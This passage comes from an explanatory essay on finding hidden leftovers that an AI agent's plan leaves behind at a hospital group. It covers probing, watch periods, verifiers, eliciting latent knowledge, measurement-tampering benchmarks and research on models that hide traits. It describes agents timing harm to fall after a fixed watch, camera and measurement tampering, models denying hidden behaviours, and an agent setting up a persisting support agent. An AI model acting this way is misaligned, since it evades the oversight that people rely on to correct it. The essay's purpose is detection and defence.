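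Longer terms reduce the work but let unwanted items last longer. A sensible compromise is to match the term to the danger, with a few days for anything that can change records and a year for something like the program that warns staff about unreadable files.

Nobody can set an expiry date on another person's beliefs. The hospital group could tell both storage suppliers that the agent's rumor was false. But each supplier earns more by quoting £10 as long as it expects the other to quote £10 too, and a correction may not change that expectation. It might even confirm to each supplier that the other has been thinking about higher prices.

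The limits also change incentives. Three-month contracts could discourage a storage supplier from training a technician, just as hard bargaining could. Once scripts, agents and contracts all expire by default, most of the remaining shortcuts depend on people. For example, a ward manager's informal promise to keep the night clerks copying old entries uses no process, account or purchase order, so it could get past every device in the table except a trajectory condition that happened to forbid it.

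## Inspecting and waiting after the plan ends

Some leftovers will get past every limit on what a plan may create, so the hospital group also has to look for them. It can read more variables on day 30, probe its systems by disconnecting things to see what fails, or keep watching after the plan ends.

### Reading and probing

An administrator can list every file, account and scheduled task on the group's machines on day 0 and again on day 30, then compare the two lists. The comparison will include the nightly script even if nobody thought to look for scripts, but it will also include every other change. If there are 4,000 differences and a reviewer needs two minutes for each, the review takes 133 hours, more than three weeks of full-time work for one person. The comparison also covers only the group's own machines.

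Probing can also find leftovers on other people's machines, because they may still depend on something the hospital group controls. System administrators use a "scream test", in which they unplug a server that nobody admits to using and wait for complaints. Similarly, the group could cancel every access key the agent held. The support agent would then be unable to open the records and would probably ask the help desk for a new password, which would alert the group to its existence. If the group blocked payments to unfamiliar companies, the hosting company would send a reminder, and the group would discover the 36-month contract.

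A probe has to cover at least one full cycle of the leftover's activity. Cutting the link to the old site from noon to one o'clock won't reveal a script that runs at 2 a.m., and a contract with one invoice a year can show no activity for a year.

Some leftovers, such as a stored access key or a copy of patient data, don't react to probes. They are like x2 in the two-variable example, which doesn't affect the sensor under any input. Probing by disconnecting the system can also do harm, because wards need the records overnight and the disconnection will set off any leftover program that starts when a regular signal stops.

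### How long to watch

Suppose a dormant leftover shows itself at a constant rate, once in 60 days on average. The probability that it has shown itself by the end of a watch of T days is

1 − exp(−T/60)

The last column below gives the chance that a leftover is still there after a quiet watch, assuming the group put the chance of a leftover at 10% on day 30.

| Length of watch | Chance of finding the leftover | Chance that one remains if nothing shows |
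|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 39% | 6.3% |
| 60 days | 63% | 3.9% |
| 180 days | 95% | 0.6% |
| 365 days | 99.8% | 0.03% |

These figures hold only if somebody recognizes the first sign. If staff recognize only one sign in three, the average time to discovery rises to 180 days, and a 180-day watch has a 63% chance of finding the leftover. Anthropic took more than two months to notice the false police tip. The first sign may also be the harm itself, such as a reverted allergy entry.

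The rate at which leftovers show up is also a guess. If half of them show up once every 60 days on average and the other half once every 600, 180 days of monitoring would catch about 60% of them. Most of the rest would be the slower kind, so another 180 days would catch only 30% of what is left.

Run-time monitoring, which is part of Ammann's revised thesis for ARIA, can catch some problems without staff knowing what sign to look for. It checks whether incoming observations fit the mathematical model of the environment and flags those that don't. If the model predicts that nobody reads records at 4 a.m., monitoring would flag the support agent's activity. It would not flag the hosting bills, which arrive on schedule, as the model predicted from the start. Monitoring helps with variables that the model lacks, but not with those that the model contains and the terminal condition leaves out.

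### When the search picks the delay

The 95% figure is based on a random delay. Suppose the group makes the watch part of the test, so that a plan passes only if nothing bad shows up within 180 days after the horizon. Hosting companies offer the agent three contracts with a low introductory price that triples after 3, 6 or 12 months. With a 30-day watch, all three contracts pass. With a 180-day watch, only the 12-month offer is sure to pass, so the agent signs that one. If the group extends the watch to 400 days, the agent looks for an 18-month offer.

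A plan with a leftover passes only if the harm shows after the watch ends. If the agent can predict when the harm will show, it will choose a plan whose harm would show after the watch, so the chance of finding the leftover is zero for any fixed end date.

A watch of random length helps somewhat. If it has a constant chance of ending each day and lasts 180 days on average, it catches a harm due after one year 13% of the time and a harm due after two years 2% of the time. That deters the agent only if delaying the harm longer makes the plan less attractive to it. This is often the case, since a supplier will charge more for 18 months of low prices than for three. A longer watch also postpones the harm, which gives people more time to find it by other means. But the harm can also be set to start whenever the watch ends, as when a supplier answers calls promptly until the review is over.

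A better protection is to keep the results of the watch out of the score. Under davidad's shutdown timer, nothing after day 30 affects which plan the search selects, so the agent gains nothing from a long delay and the simple calculation applies again. This separation is hard to maintain over many plans, because if the group uses what it learned from one watch to choose or retrain its next agent, it starts selecting for leftovers that the watch missed.

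### What a program will ever do

If the leftover is a program, the group can simulate it instead of waiting. A Turing machine is a very simple model of a computer. Of the Turing machines with two symbols and five states that eventually stop when started on a blank tape, the slowest takes 47,176,870 steps. At one step per second, it would run for 546 days, but a laptop can simulate the run almost instantly.

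However, no method can answer such questions for every program. Nayebi's proof that nobody can always predict whether a created agent will do harm also covers leftovers. For example, a leftover might run one step of some program each night and erase the records if the program ever finishes. Nayebi extends the result to checkers that can consult transcripts from AI oversight methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge.

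This rules out a single method for all programs, but a programmer could probably still settle the question for the hospital's nightly script by reading it. Nayebi mentions allowing only agents simple enough to check, but thinks people are unlikely to accept this. Such a restriction seems more acceptable for leftovers. The group could keep scripts that follow a short approved pattern and delete the rest, although this wouldn't work for the support agent.

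Questions with a time limit are easier. Nayebi asks whether the agent does harm within a fixed number of steps, H. The verifier simulates the agent many times for up to H steps, adds random noise to each result for privacy, and averages the noisy results. The running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The verifier learns nothing beyond "safe" or "unsafe", so the company that runs the support agent could let the hospital group test it without handing over its code.

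The result covers nothing after step H. If the search can use H, it has the same incentive to select plans whose harm comes later as it had with the 180-day watch. The simulator also has to reproduce the agent's surroundings, which at the hospital include doctors, clerks and suppliers.

Even within H, the test is loose. Nayebi defines "safe" as a zero probability of harm, but the verifier outputs "safe" whenever the average is below one quarter, so an agent that causes harm in 10% of runs would usually pass. People can set a stricter threshold. If they see no harm in about 3,000 accurate runs, they can be 95% confident that the harm rate is below one in 1,000.

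### The diamond in the vault

The AI that planned the move may have the information that the inspectors lack. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), the Alignment Research Center's first technical report, describes the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the AI predicts what the cameras will show after a series of actions, and another part searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some of these actions keep the diamond safe. Others let a thief take it but tamper with the cameras so that the footage looks the same. To predict the footage correctly, the AI may have to represent the tampering internally. The aim is to train the AI to report what it knows about the diamond.

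The obvious method is to ask the AI questions people know the answers to and reward it for being right. But the AI could learn to report either what it believes or what a human judge would conclude from the available evidence, and the two give the same answers whenever the judge is right.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proved that training an AI to report what it knows can fail because the AI may learn to imitate the judge instead. If the judge makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, honest reporting and imitation earn the same reward, so a method with no other way to prefer honest reporting may produce imitation. If the judge makes mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict, every fully capable AI ends up imitating the judge. The first result shows only that training may fail, and it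 doesn't rule out methods that also look inside the model.

The vault's cameras give false readings, but the hospital's four readings are true. A perfectly honest AI would confirm all four and would not have to mention the script unless somebody asked. Friedl and colleagues define a question as a request for the value of one named variable, so somebody has to think of the variable before asking about it.

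An honest answer also covers only what the AI believes. The vault's AI has information about a theft that has already happened, but the hospital's agent may not have predicted that a doctor would correct an allergy on day 45, or that the old supplier would dismiss its staff. Honest answers would help most with leftovers that the agent knows about but nobody can measure, such as the support agent.

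### Detecting tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt et al., 2023) turns the vault into an experiment, using short generated Python programs in which a "protector" and a "robber" act on a list that contains a diamond. Three measurements then check the list's shine, its hardness and whether its printed description mentions a diamond. In one program, the robber swaps the diamond for an equally hard rock, and the protector has rewritten the other two measurements to pass, so all three pass even though the diamond is gone.

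The researchers trained small language models to predict the measurements. They then tried to turn each model into a detector that could separate real successes from fake ones, without using labels showing which were which. For the diamond programs, the training data had 5,000 simple examples in which the measurements were always right and 20,000 harder ones, of which 10% were fakes.

Four methods beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs. Some also beat them on AI-written stories about companies and on edited texts, but fell well short of a detector trained on the true answers. On a fourth set, which contained faulty functions that passed their tests, no method closed much of the gap between the baselines and that detector.

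One of the better methods learned from cases where the measurements contradicted each other, since contradictions suggest interference. That clue is missing when a plan leaves hidden state behind but all the readings are true and agree.

### Getting models to disclose secrets

More recently, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors can get a model to reveal something it was trained to hide. The researchers built three kinds of model. One gave hints about a secret word, one followed encoded instructions, and one knew the user's gender, and all three denied this when asked. A smaller AI model acted as auditor. The most effective method was to write the first few words of the model's reply, as if it had begun to confess, and let the model continue. This worked more than 90% of the time with the instructions and the gender,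 but rarely with the secret word.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained many copies of a model to have known habits, then trained one small add-on that makes any copy describe its own habits. They tested it on 56 other models that researchers had trained not to confess their hidden habits. An AI auditor with the add-on identified the habit within ten guesses 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. On a model with one hidden aim and 52 related habits, the add-on brought out 16 of the habits but never the aim.

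A copy of a model can also be less secretive than the original. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, trained new models to imitate the everyday chat of 14 secret-keeping ones. When asked directly, the originals admitted their hidden trait 22% of the time and the imitators 65%, with each imitator measured at the point in training when it admitted the trait most often. The increase was much smaller when the imitator was a smaller model with a different starting point, or when the original had learned secrecy by another training method.

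*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports the highest success rate, exposing hidden behavior in all seven models tested. But the researchers had screened 13 models and kept only those that clearly showed the behavior.

A model's confession is not proof, either. In *Did you lie?* (2026), an ordinary model with no implanted objective falsely confessed on 4 of 22 yes/no questions, and one of its false claims was that it had a hidden objective.

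All of these secrets are traits that researchers put into a model. A leftover is something an agent did, so it may be possible to check the agent's report against the action log. The closest experiment is in OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), which trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second report after each answer. In it, the model lists its explicit and implicit instructions and assesses whether it followed each one. Training rewarded the report only for honesty, and admitting a fault never lowered the main answer's score. In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke its instructions without confessing in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI found that most of these failures occurred because the model was confused or hadn't noticed its mistake.

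A report of this kind covers only what the instructions cover, so it need not list a 36-month contract that breaks none of them. The hospital group could add an instruction to report everything the agent set up, signed or promised that will last past day 30, and ask for the report before the agent exits. This would take almost no effort and might well reveal the script, the contract and the unlisted account. It would not reveal anything the support agent had since set up without telling the first agent.
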